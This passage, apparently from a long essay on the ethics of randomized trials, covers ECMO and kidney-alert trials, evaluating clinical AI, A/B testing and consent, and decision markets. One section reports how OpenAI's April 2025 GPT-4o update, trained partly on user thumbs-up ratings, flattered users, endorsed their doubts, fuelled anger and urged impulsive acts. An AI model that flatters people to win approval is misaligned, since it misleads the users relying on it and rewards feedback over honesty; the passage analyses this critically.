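When the team stopped randomizing, 4 of 10 infants on conventional care had died and all 9 on ECMO had lived. Of the next 20 infants, who all received ECMO, 19 survived. Before the trial, the team had found 13 comparable infants in the hospitals' records, of whom 11 (85%) had died on conventional care. In the trial, the death rate on conventional care was 40%. With numbers this small, the gap could be due to chance, and Ware notes that his team had searched the records for groups with high mortality. But if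 the true rate was nearer 40%, comparing ECMO with the old records would have greatly exaggerated its benefit.

The lower death rate also made the trial longer. At 80% mortality, the fourth death would have come after about five infants on conventional care instead of ten. Ware points out that a conventional trial with the same aims would have needed only ten infants in each group, almost the same number his team ended up with. They had rejected that design because eight or more of the ten infants on conventional care might have died at the death rate they expected.

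Berry considered even this trial unethical, given what doctors already knew about ECMO. But some of Ware's colleagues thought he should have kept randomizing after the fourth death, because the last 20 infants had no comparison group.

British doctors were still unconvinced. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that 55 hospitals enrolled 185 infants between 1993 and 1995. The trial randomly assigned each infant either to go to one of five specialist centres for possible ECMO or to stay on conventional care. Of the 93 infants referred for ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 on conventional care. The organizers stopped the trial early on the advice of an independent monitoring committee. Referral saved about one life for every three or four infants referred.

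If the infants on conventional care had died at the same rate as those referred for ECMO, about 24 fewer of them would have died. The trial didn't necessarily cause those 24 deaths, because doctors disagreed about ECMO at the time and many of these infants might not have been referred for it without a trial. Some of the 93 infants who were referred for ECMO in the trial might not have been referred otherwise.

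Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, combined these trials with a small fourth one and estimated that ECMO reduced the risk of death before leaving hospital by 56%. They caution that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate benefits, because people stop them when the measured benefit is high. The British trial provided most of the evidence. It also supplied information that the American trials could not, including follow-up to age four, when children in the ECMO group were still more likely to have survived without severe disability. However, among 35 infants with a hole in the diaphragm, only three reached that age, all from the ECMO group.

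The adaptive rule in Michigan protected the infants in that trial, but the two later trials gave conventional care to 102 more infants, of whom 58 died. In *Our study 20 years on*, Macrae and Field (2016), two doctors involved in the British trial, write that the poor quality of the early American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. *The Story of ECMO*, another retrospective, instead describes the 1985 trial as the critical one.

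Even if a few more infants in Michigan had received conventional care, the later trials might still have been needed. Macrae and Field say doctors also worried about the lack of evidence on cost-effectiveness, which a trial of a dozen infants in one hospital couldn't have provided. But a trial that spares its own participants and persuades almost nobody can shift the burden to later patients, who may have to take part in another trial or go without the treatment while doctors argue.

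### Kidney alerts that seemed harmless

ECMO turned out to be as good as its supporters believed, which makes withholding it look worse in hindsight. Computerized alerts for acute kidney injury did not turn out as well. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that affects up to 18% of general hospital patients. The software checks blood tests for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and notifies the doctors. The alert is a fixed rule, not a learned model, and it draws attention to a result already in the patient's record, so it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

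Seven of ten studies without randomization found better patient outcomes with kidney alerts, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, the report of a later trial. The randomized trials were less favourable. In the first, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues sent alerts for 1,201 patients at one American hospital and withheld them for 1,192 others. The alerts didn't reduce kidney damage, dialysis or deaths. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* gives the odds of death as 16% higher with alerts, with a 95% interval from 19% lower to 68% higher.

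Wilson's group then ran a larger trial in six American hospitals, published in the *BMJ* in 2021. They again randomized patients to alerts or usual care and found no benefit overall. In the non-teaching hospitals, however, more patients died when doctors received alerts. If the alerts caused those deaths, an ethics committee that had required alerts for every patient, on the ground that patients have a right to the best available information, would have exposed the usual-care patients there to the same danger.

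There are good reasons to doubt that the alerts caused the deaths. When researchers check many subgroups, at least one is likely to do badly by luck. If an alert has no effect on anyone, checking ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% level gives about a 22% chance of finding apparent harm in at least one. The first trial also had a worrying subgroup result, but it was a different one, with more dialysis among patients on surgical wards. We would expect this kind of inconsistency between trials if the results were due to chance.

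The overall result also limits how much harm the alerts can have done, unless benefits elsewhere offset it. Suppose that a fifth of the patients were in non-teaching hospitals and that alerts raised the death rate there by 4 percentage points. If the overall effect was zero, the alerts must have lowered the death rate by 1 point in the other hospitals. That could have happened if teaching hospitals had specialists who knew how to respond to an alert. But the trial didn't assign hospitals to be teaching or non-teaching, so it can't show which difference between them mattered.

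The harm is plausible, though, because alerts change treatment. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. When doctors received alerts, they consulted kidney specialists more often, used more dialysis and gave fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse, but deaths did not fall. Dialysis saves some patients but carries risks for others who might have recovered without it.

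The subgroup result is therefore weak evidence that alerts kill people in smaller hospitals, but it is a good reason not to assume that alerts are safe there. Withholding them in a further trial would not be plainly wrong. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) describes how Wilson's group later randomized a different kind of alert. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that a further analysis of the first trial pointed to older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine as those who might benefit. This is also a subgroup finding, and someone would need to test it in new patients before denying alerts to everyone else.

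### Whether accuracy on test cases ends the uncertainty

The kidney alert applied a standard definition to a laboratory result, so there was little dispute about its accuracy, but that didn't show whether it helped patients. The same is true of an AI model that outperforms doctors on test cases. *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (Youssef, Nichol and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 11 people who worked on trials of AI for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. One thought that better screening was enough to show a benefit to patients. Another said that an AI can be better than humans at a task without improving outcomes, and that only a randomized trial could show whether it improves them.

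An AI can detect a disease accurately and still leave fewer children treated. Suppose that of 100 children with the disease, 50 normally see an eye specialist, who detects it in 45 and treats 40. A clinic then screens all 100 with an AI, which detects 90 cases, but only 35 of those children get to a specialist for treatment. The AI has doubled the number of cases found, but five fewer children are treated. This did not happen in the randomized trial that Youssef and colleagues used as their starting point, which reported that AI increased follow-up as well as screening, but testing the AI on images alone could not have ruled it out.

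Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that researchers should compare the whole course of care with and without the AI, including waiting times, unnecessary investigations and whether patients reach treatment. She adds that a doctor who examines the retina may notice a swollen optic nerve, which a program built to find one disease would miss.

Evidence that an AI is accurate can largely end equipoise if the benefit of acting on an accurate reading is already well established. If earlier trials have shown that treating a disease early prevents blindness, the same clinic gives the same treatment, and the AI only reads the same image more accurately, withholding its reading is hard to justify. The case for a trial is stronger when a person has to decide what to do with the AI's output, as clinicians in Kenya did.

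### Whose disagreement counts

Freedman had expert clinicians in mind. With a new AI tool, the people who know the model best may be its developers, who have money at stake, while the doctors who know the patients may never have used it. A developer's confidence alone shouldn't end equipoise, and a doctor's distrust of computers alone shouldn't create it. Freedman's description of an honest dispute, in which each side recognizes that the other has evidence, is useful here.

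In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 14 American experts considered an AI that screens children for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist checking each result. The panel included ophthalmologists, ethicists, two patient advocates and one person from the AI industry. Asked about equipoise, most thought AI was not very different from other medical interventions. Several said the relevant uncertainty was about what happens after screening, such as follow-up and treatment, while two thought screening alone could be enough.

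The panel split almost evenly on whether evaluating clinical AI differs significantly from evaluating anything else in medicine. Members agreed that researchers should compare AI tools with existing care and check whether patients can get treatment after a positive result. But only 10 members rated the statements in the second round, so "strong agreement" could mean eight people. Their views are useful as a list of things to check, but poor evidence of what the wider profession believes.

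Experts may also be uncertain about a tool in one place and not in another. One of Youssef and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that usual care varies enormously, and that some health systems may already have an AI. A trial has to test whether the AI is as good as a specialist where children see one every year, but where most children are never screened, a less accurate tool may still be much better than what they have now. A committee in Boston therefore can't decide for a clinic in Nairobi whether the tool's benefit is uncertain, and the kidney-alert trial suggests that the answer may differ even between hospitals in the same country.

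### When the model changes during a trial

An ECMO machine stays much the same during a trial, but a company may replace an AI model several times. If a new version does better on test cases, clinicians may feel obliged to use it for their patients, including those in the trial.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair even if the researchers switch versions during the trial, as Penda may have done, but averaging the results over the versions can hide a change in the effect. If the old version cuts treatment failures from 10% to 8%, the new one raises them from 10% to 12%, and half of the patients come under each version, the trial will show no difference.

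An update also affects the decision to stop a trial. Suppose the company replaces the model a week before the results convince the monitoring committee that the tool helps. The evidence then supports a version that patients will no longer get. If the change is small, it would be unreasonable to start again, because no trial of AI could ever end if every small update restarted it. But if the new version gives different advice in a large share of cases, experts could reasonably be uncertain again about whether the tool helps. Sullivan recommends deciding beforehand which changes require fresh testing, new information for patients or independent review. One way to decide would be to run both versions on stored records and set a limit on how often their advice may differ.

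### Withholding once benefit looks likely

One argument for stopping a trial as soon as the advice looks helpful is that the next patient gains nothing from a more precise estimate, and the person asking her to go without the advice already thinks she would do better with it. When the Boston team stopped randomizing, the usual test gave a p-value of 0.054, just short of significance. Ware calculated that, even giving no weight to the earlier reports on ECMO, the probability that it was worse than conventional care was only about 1%. He found it hard to defend randomizing another infant at that point, and he rejected the argument that treatments are equal until a test shows a significant difference. The next infant in the block would have received ECMO anyway. If that infant had survived, the p-value would have fallen to 0.043, but it is hard to believe that this one result would have changed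 the ethics of the trial.

At the death rates found in the British trial, the formula from the Kenyan example gives about 52 infants per group for an 80% chance of a significant result. The trial enrolled about 40 more in each group, and at those rates about 11 of the extra infants in the conventional group died who would have lived if referred for ECMO. Nobody knew the true rates in advance, and a trial of 104 infants would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. The trial's main purpose was also to measure survival without severe disability at one year, which takes longer to observe than death, but 11 deaths is still a great many to accept for greater confidence.

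The case for continuing a trial is that early impressions are often wrong. If two treatments are equally good and researchers test the results at five evenly spaced points, each time at the 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a difference at least once. Ten studies of kidney alerts were encouraging on the whole, but randomized trials then failed to confirm the benefit. In Boston, records suggested that 85% of infants would die on conventional care, but 40% did. A result that convinces the researchers may also fail to convince anyone else, in which case other patients go without the treatment or enter another trial.

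Freedman would continue the trial until no open-minded clinician who saw the results would still prefer the old treatment. This takes account of the people the trial has to convince, but it means the trial must last until the slowest of them is convinced, and he concedes that some hard cases remain. A smaller exploration share doesn't remove the difficulty either. Ware disliked schemes that spend a long time giving a few patients what looks like the worse treatment, because each of those patients is still worse off.

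Researchers should give a lot of weight to how much a patient stands to lose. Withholding ECMO led to roughly one additional death for every three or four infants. If Penda's tool lowered treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%, withholding it would lead to one additional failure for every 500 patients, and most failures are far less serious than a death. With a risk that small, it seems reasonable to continue randomizing until the evidence would persuade a sceptical clinic, provided that patients have agreed and someone is monitoring for rare, severe harm. When the likely loss is a life, researchers should accept weaker proof and decide, before enrolling anyone, how many deaths will end the randomization.

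They should also let someone else apply the rule. The people running a trial may be too attached to the treatment, or too eager for a publishable result, to judge when the uncertainty has ended. Ware's team first thought a small trial in one place didn't need an outside board. He later wrote that a board might have given them valuable help with their hardest decisions.

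## A/B tests of a chatbot, and the question of consent

Many randomized tests of AI systems are never announced, so no outside board can oversee them. Software companies routinely compare versions of a product in A/B tests. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people who run such tests on social media platforms don't ask users for consent and rarely tell them. In April 2025, OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT partly on the basis of an A/B test, then withdrew that version within days.

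### How the update came to flatter people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

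For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users regardless of the merits of what they say. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

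Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI tested several candidates this way, and that users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

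The experts who tried the model by hand were less happy with it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's account is milder, saying that some testers thought the model felt slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Either way, the company relied on favourable figures from users over a warning it couldn't quantify.

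OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained that the chatbot called them geniuses. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What the A/B test could and couldn't show

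The new version probably did cause the higher ratings and more frequent visits seen in the test. Some people remained attached to GPT-4o long afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI planned to retire the model in February 2026, about 0.1% of users still used it every day, and some of them objected that its successor was cold.

But random assignment gives a sound answer only about the outcome measured, over the period measured. OpenAI's test compared how much people liked the two versions, so it could not detect a difference in how many people quarrelled with their families or made a rash decision after taking the chatbot's advice.

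Another problem was that OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to judge it. A model can earn them by being more useful or more flattering, and the test would favour it either way. Korom and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Kenya, where one OpenAI model graded notes that clinicians had revised on the advice of another OpenAI model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may enjoy one compliment from a chatbot but begin to doubt its praise after twenty. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* identifies the short time horizon of technology companies' A/B tests as a major difference from medical trials.

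The result also depends on the version used for comparison, presumably the one from March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. If each update flatters users slightly more than the last and wins its test, the chatbot can become much more flattering over time without any single test showing a large change.

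A small test can also miss rare harm even if someone measures it. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Suppose a new version would raise that rate by a fifth, to 0.084%. With 10,000 users in each group, we would expect 7 cases with the old version and about 8 with the new one. By the sample-size formula from the Kenyan example, the test would need about 616,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That is huge for a medical trial, but the two groups together would include only about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

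About 86 more people in the group with the new version would show such signs. If the company instead released that version to everyone, about 112,000 more people would. Signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis, and a friendlier chatbot might lead people to reveal more, so the company would have to check some cases in another way. The company also couldn't justify the test if it already expected the harm.

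### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In its first account, it said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

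These changes address the choice of outcome more clearly than the length of the test. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up, but someone who relies on a chatbot for hours a day may be very satisfied with it. Daily use also remained a target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT circulated goals in October 2025 that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company's spokesperson told them that people coming back shows the product is useful, which is often true, but HH had also brought people back.

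A longer experiment had already finished by then. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. Access to voice mode made no difference to their mental and social outcomes, but the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. The second finding is weaker evidence because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may use it more. MIT Media Lab therefore describes the links with heavy use as correlations.

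ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI could show that message to a random half of users and ask both halves some months later how they are. It could also keep a random 1% of users on the old version for six months after an update. Everyone received HH, so there was no comparison group for studying its slower effects. The 1% would only be keeping what they already had, but that would be hard to defend if the old version turned out to be the dangerous one. Either test would have to ask people about their lives, which is difficult without telling them that they are in a study.

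### With and without consent

Patients in Penda's formal trial gave written consent, so they could have refused, while people in the ChatGPT test had agreed at most to a company's general terms.

Hospitals also run randomized tests without asking each patient. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes ten that NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, completed in a year. Staff found that changing a few sentences in a telephone script led more patients to book preventive check-ups. They also found that reminder letters didn't work and that calls to discharged patients did not reduce readmissions. NYU Langone treated such projects as quality improvement, meaning work to improve its own services, which doesn't normally require individual consent.

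The hospital and OpenAI both changed a service without asking the people who used it. But a patient who received the less effective letter lost very little, and the hospital was measuring outcomes that matter to patients, such as readmission. How a chatbot replies to someone in distress matters more than the wording of a reminder, even if the company tests both with the same software. Testing a chatbot's personality may still have seemed just as harmless. OpenAI says that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, and that this use had been less common even a year earlier.

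Asking for consent can distort a test's results. Volunteers for an early version are probably more enthusiastic than other users, and people who know that a company is studying flattery will look out for it. Vogt, Heck and colleagues explain in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that ethics boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials when asking for it would make them impracticable, for instance because the results would no longer show how a treatment works in ordinary practice.

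Some designs fall between full consent and none. Researchers can explain the test to people afterwards, or randomize first and then ask for consent. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, a public survey, found that most respondents considered the second approach ethical, though its scenarios involved a common food supplement. A chatbot company could publish the kinds of tests it runs and offer a setting to opt out of all of them. Users who opted out would differ from the rest, but the comparison among those who remained would still be fair.

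### Facebook, and experiments nobody designs

The best-known dispute over an unannounced test concerns Facebook. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the test in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. It involved about 700,000 users for one week, according to Nautilus. The company hid some of friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of their negative posts from another, then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. The effect was tiny, about one word in a thousand. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published a note of concern about whether users had consented and been able to opt out.

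Facebook's ordinary software also decided which posts people saw, and nobody had consented to each of those choices. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, therefore treat the case as part of a wider pattern in which people condemn a test of two policies although they would have accepted either one for everybody. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people objected to what Facebook did, not to the random assignment. That seems right here, since few people would want a company to hide their friends' good news, whether from half of its users or all of them.

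Kramer and his colleagues planned their experiment, so somebody could have reviewed it first. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) consider AI systems that experiment automatically. For example, a navigation app might occasionally send a driver down an unfamiliar street to find out how long it takes, then use the result to update its estimates and select the next street to test. No engineer chooses which driver gets the slower street, and there is no obvious moment to ask for the driver's consent. Bird and colleagues consider the problem urgent because companies could use such systems in transport and health care, and they argue that some common safeguards are poorly suited to automatic experiments.

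The burden can also fall unevenly. A system that explores where it is most uncertain will experiment more on people it has little data about, who may belong to minorities. Reviewers can still assess the system in advance. They can decide which actions it may try, limit how often it tries them on any one person, and have it record the probability of each action it could have chosen, so that others can check who bore the burden.

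### Do people object to the test or to what it tests?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections. He either prints a safety checklist on doctors' badges, puts it on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, the badges averaged 3.9, the posters 4.4 and the experiment 2.7. Each participant rated only one of these plans. Further studies covered other subjects, with these percentages of people calling each plan inappropriate:

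| Subject | Policy A | Policy B | A and B added | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

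The fourth column, added here to the published figures, shows why Dietvorst and colleagues were unconvinced. They imagine an experiment that serves people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment even if nobody dislikes experiments. In the table, the experiment never drew noticeably more objections than the two policies combined. Dietvorst and colleagues also estimated that people would have given whichever policy they liked less an average rating of 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments.

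Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) settled that point in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking each of 1,955 people about both policies and the experiment. Across five scenarios, 24% called the experiment inappropriate but neither of the policies. The dessert example can't explain their answers. In four of the five scenarios, people also rated the experiment lower, on average, than whichever policy they liked less. However, while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

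Dietvorst and colleagues also objected to the medical scenarios. A director who tests posters against badges seems to deny some patients a cheap precaution, and a doctor who randomizes his patients' drugs may be breaking the law. These criticisms are fair, but the scenarios on genetic testing and retirement plans produced similar results.

Familiarity with medicine doesn't seem to remove the aversion. Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was lowest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was clear that experts didn't already know the answer.

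Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, disputes how widely the finding applies. She and two colleagues reproduced the original result but did not find it consistently in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the modified versions changed many things at once, such as the number of questions and whether people judged a doctor or several hospitals. Nobody can therefore tell which change mattered, or whether participants had stopped paying attention.

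People's choices may also differ from their moral judgments. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied this using a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of participants chose an experiment as the morally best way to compare two kinds of reminder. When other participants made a choice that could determine what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. But participants could later earn money by predicting the results. They were also choosing for other people, so their choices don't show that the households would have agreed.

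So a sizeable minority probably does object to experiments themselves, though the share varies a lot with the subject and the wording. Most of the evidence comes from imaginary cases. The research closest to chatbots may be a study of low-stakes company tests by Dietvorst and his co-authors. It found that people disliked a test no more than they disliked its worse option.

Consent is part of the explanation. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% said this about a policy for everyone, although its effects were equally untested and nobody had consented to it either. This inconsistency is relevant to GPT-4o because OpenAI tried HH on a small number of people and then released it, without advance notice, on a service with 500 million weekly users.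 If consent matters, the release needed it at least as much as the test did. That doesn't excuse the test, since OpenAI could have told the people in it that they were trying something new. Vogt and colleagues report, however, that substantial numbers of people still object when a scenario specifies that researchers will obtain consent.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act cover real-world tests of high-risk AI systems that are not yet on the market. High-risk systems include many that assess borrowers or the risk that someone will reoffend. The company needs an authority's approval for its test plan, and the test may normally last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must give informed consent beforehand and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The test must also allow the AI's recommendations to be reversed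 or disregarded.

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The testing rules apply only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much they can achieve before then. Even afterwards, they won't generally cover an A/B test of an ordinary chatbot or a trial that withholds a tool already on sale.

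American rules depend mainly on who funds the work and what it is for. The federal regulations on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, apply mostly to research that the government funds or conducts. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital can therefore call a test of two letters quality improvement if it only wants to know which works for its own patients, but a university running the same test to learn what works in general is doing research. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that randomization alone may not make an evaluation research. A company that tests its own product with its own money is usually outside these rules.

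Even research can go ahead without consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment with vaccination advertisements on Meta's platform in six countries. A university ethics board in Texas approved it without informed consent because the researchers saw only totals and no personal data. That reason addresses privacy but not how the advertisements might affect people, a question that matters more for a chatbot that gives personal advice.

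The American line can also discourage learning, because a hospital may face more scrutiny for comparing two letters and publishing the result than for sending an untested letter to everybody.

### People who can't refuse

A ChatGPT user who dislikes experiments can stop using the product, but a defendant can't choose another court and a family can't choose another child-protection agency. In a 2019 talk with the same title as her paper, Meyer argues that organizations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control the means of finding out what their policies do. Her argument applies well to risk scores, which a county might otherwise impose on every case for years without knowing whether they help. But people who can't leave also can't protect themselves from a careless experiment, so they need stronger safeguards.

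Asking for consent would often achieve little. Someone in custody may fear that refusing will annoy the official about to decide on his bail. Defendants with short criminal records would have reason to want the commissioner to see their scores, while those with long records would have reason to refuse, so most participants would come from the first group. In child protection, asking would also reveal the report to the family, which could put a child in danger.

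The law addresses part of this problem. US rules for research funded by the federal health department count people held before trial as prisoners and give them additional protection. The EU's AI Act lets law enforcement agencies test AI systems on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome harms those people and that the agency deletes their data afterwards. Read strictly, the no-harm condition would rule out a trial like the one in Dane County, because the score changed which people had to post cash bail and nobody could have promised beforehand that this would leave no one worse off.

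When people can't refuse to take part in a trial, someone independent should be able to refuse for them. A county could seek approval from a board that includes defence lawyers, or parents who have been through an investigation, and let the board stop the trial if one group does badly. It could announce the trial publicly without telling individual families that they are in it. The agency should randomize only between procedures it could properly use for everyone, so it could withhold a score at random but not jail people or remove children at random. Defendants and families should also be able to find out afterwards which group they were in, so that someone the commissioner jailed after seeing a mistaken score can challenge it.

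## Paying forecasters for honest answers about each option: decision markets

In the cases so far, randomizing decisions was a way to check advice already given. It can also change what advisers say, if their client pays them for accuracy and they know which of their claims the client will be able to check.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a manager who has to hire one of two software developers, A or B, and wants to know how likely each is to finish a project on time. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, the manager asks a group of forecasters for both probabilities. They report one after another, and each can see and change the current figures. When the market closes, the manager looks at the final figures and hires one of the developers. If he hires A, he finds out whether A finishes on time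 and can pay the forecasters according to how accurate they were about A. Their forecasts about B are now counterfactual and can't be checked, so in Hanson's design the bets on B are void.

### Payments that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster maximizes her expected payment by reporting the probability she believes. It is strictly proper if any other report would lower her expected payment. A flat fee of $5 is proper but not strictly proper, because she receives $5 whatever she reports.

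One strictly proper formula pays

$1,000 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the developer finishes on time and 0 if not. Suppose a forecaster believes that B has a 60% chance. If she says 60%, she receives $840 if B is on time and $640 if he is late, so she expects $760. If she says 80%, she expects $720, and if she says 100%, $600. Squaring the gap is essential. If the manager deducted $1,000 times the gap itself, she would expect $520 from saying 60% and $600 from saying 100%, so it would pay her to exaggerate.

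In a market, each forecaster receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast she replaced, so the manager doesn't pay twice for the same information. The forecaster can't change the earlier forecast, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. With this formula, she expects to earn $1,000 times the square of her correction, or $90 if she moves B from 30% to 60% and believes the new figure.

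### Why hiring the favourite rewards lying

Suppose the market stands at 80% for A and 30% for B, and one forecaster has yet to report. She agrees about A, but she has worked with B and believes his chance is 60%. The manager will hire whoever has the higher final figure.

If she is honest, the manager hires A and she earns nothing, because she left the figure for A alone and the bets on B are void. If she puts A at 50% and B at 60%, the manager hires B and she expects to earn $90. Her false figure for A costs her nothing, since nobody will ever check it. The manager gets a developer who has a 60% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

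If others could still report after her, one of them might restore A to 80% and earn $90. She could avoid this by leaving A alone and exaggerating B to 81%. The exaggeration costs her about $44, so she still expects to earn about $46. A later forecaster with the same beliefs would earn nothing by correcting B, because the manager would then hire A and the correction would be void. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, discuss a similar case and warn that a market can get stuck at false figures in this way.

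These markets reward honest warnings especially poorly. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but an expert believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing for her warning. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she can expect a reward (about $111 under the formula above) for predicting that solar would probably lose money.

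### Dividing the score by the probability

Chen and colleagues' solution in 2011 was to let chance make the final choice. The manager may strongly favour the developer with the better forecast, but each must have some probability of getting the job. In other words, the rule for choosing needs full support. The manager then divides the score for the developer he hires by the probability with which he hired him. If d is that probability and s is the score the forecaster expects for her figure, her expected payment for that developer is

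d × (s / d) = s

The probability cancels, as it does in inverse propensity weighting. Across both developers, she expects the same total as if the manager could hire both and score every forecast, so she gains nothing by influencing which one he hires.

In the example, let the manager hire the developer with the lower figure 5% of the time. This is what the last forecaster can expect under three schemes:

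| How the manager hires and pays | Honest report (A 80%, B 60%) | False report (A 50%, B 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the favourite | $0 | $90 |
| Hires the other developer 5% of the time, ordinary payments | $4.50 | $81 |
| Hires the other developer 5% of the time, payments divided by the probability | $90 | $0 |

In the bottom row, if she reports honestly, B has a 5% chance of getting the job and the manager multiplies any payment for him by 20, so her knowledge of B is worth 0.05 × 20 × $90 = $90. If she lies, B's chance rises to 95%, but the manager divides the payment by 0.95, so her knowledge of B is still worth $90. The lie also leaves A with a 5% chance, and because her false figure for him is wrong by 30 points, it costs her 0.05 × 20 × $90 = $90.

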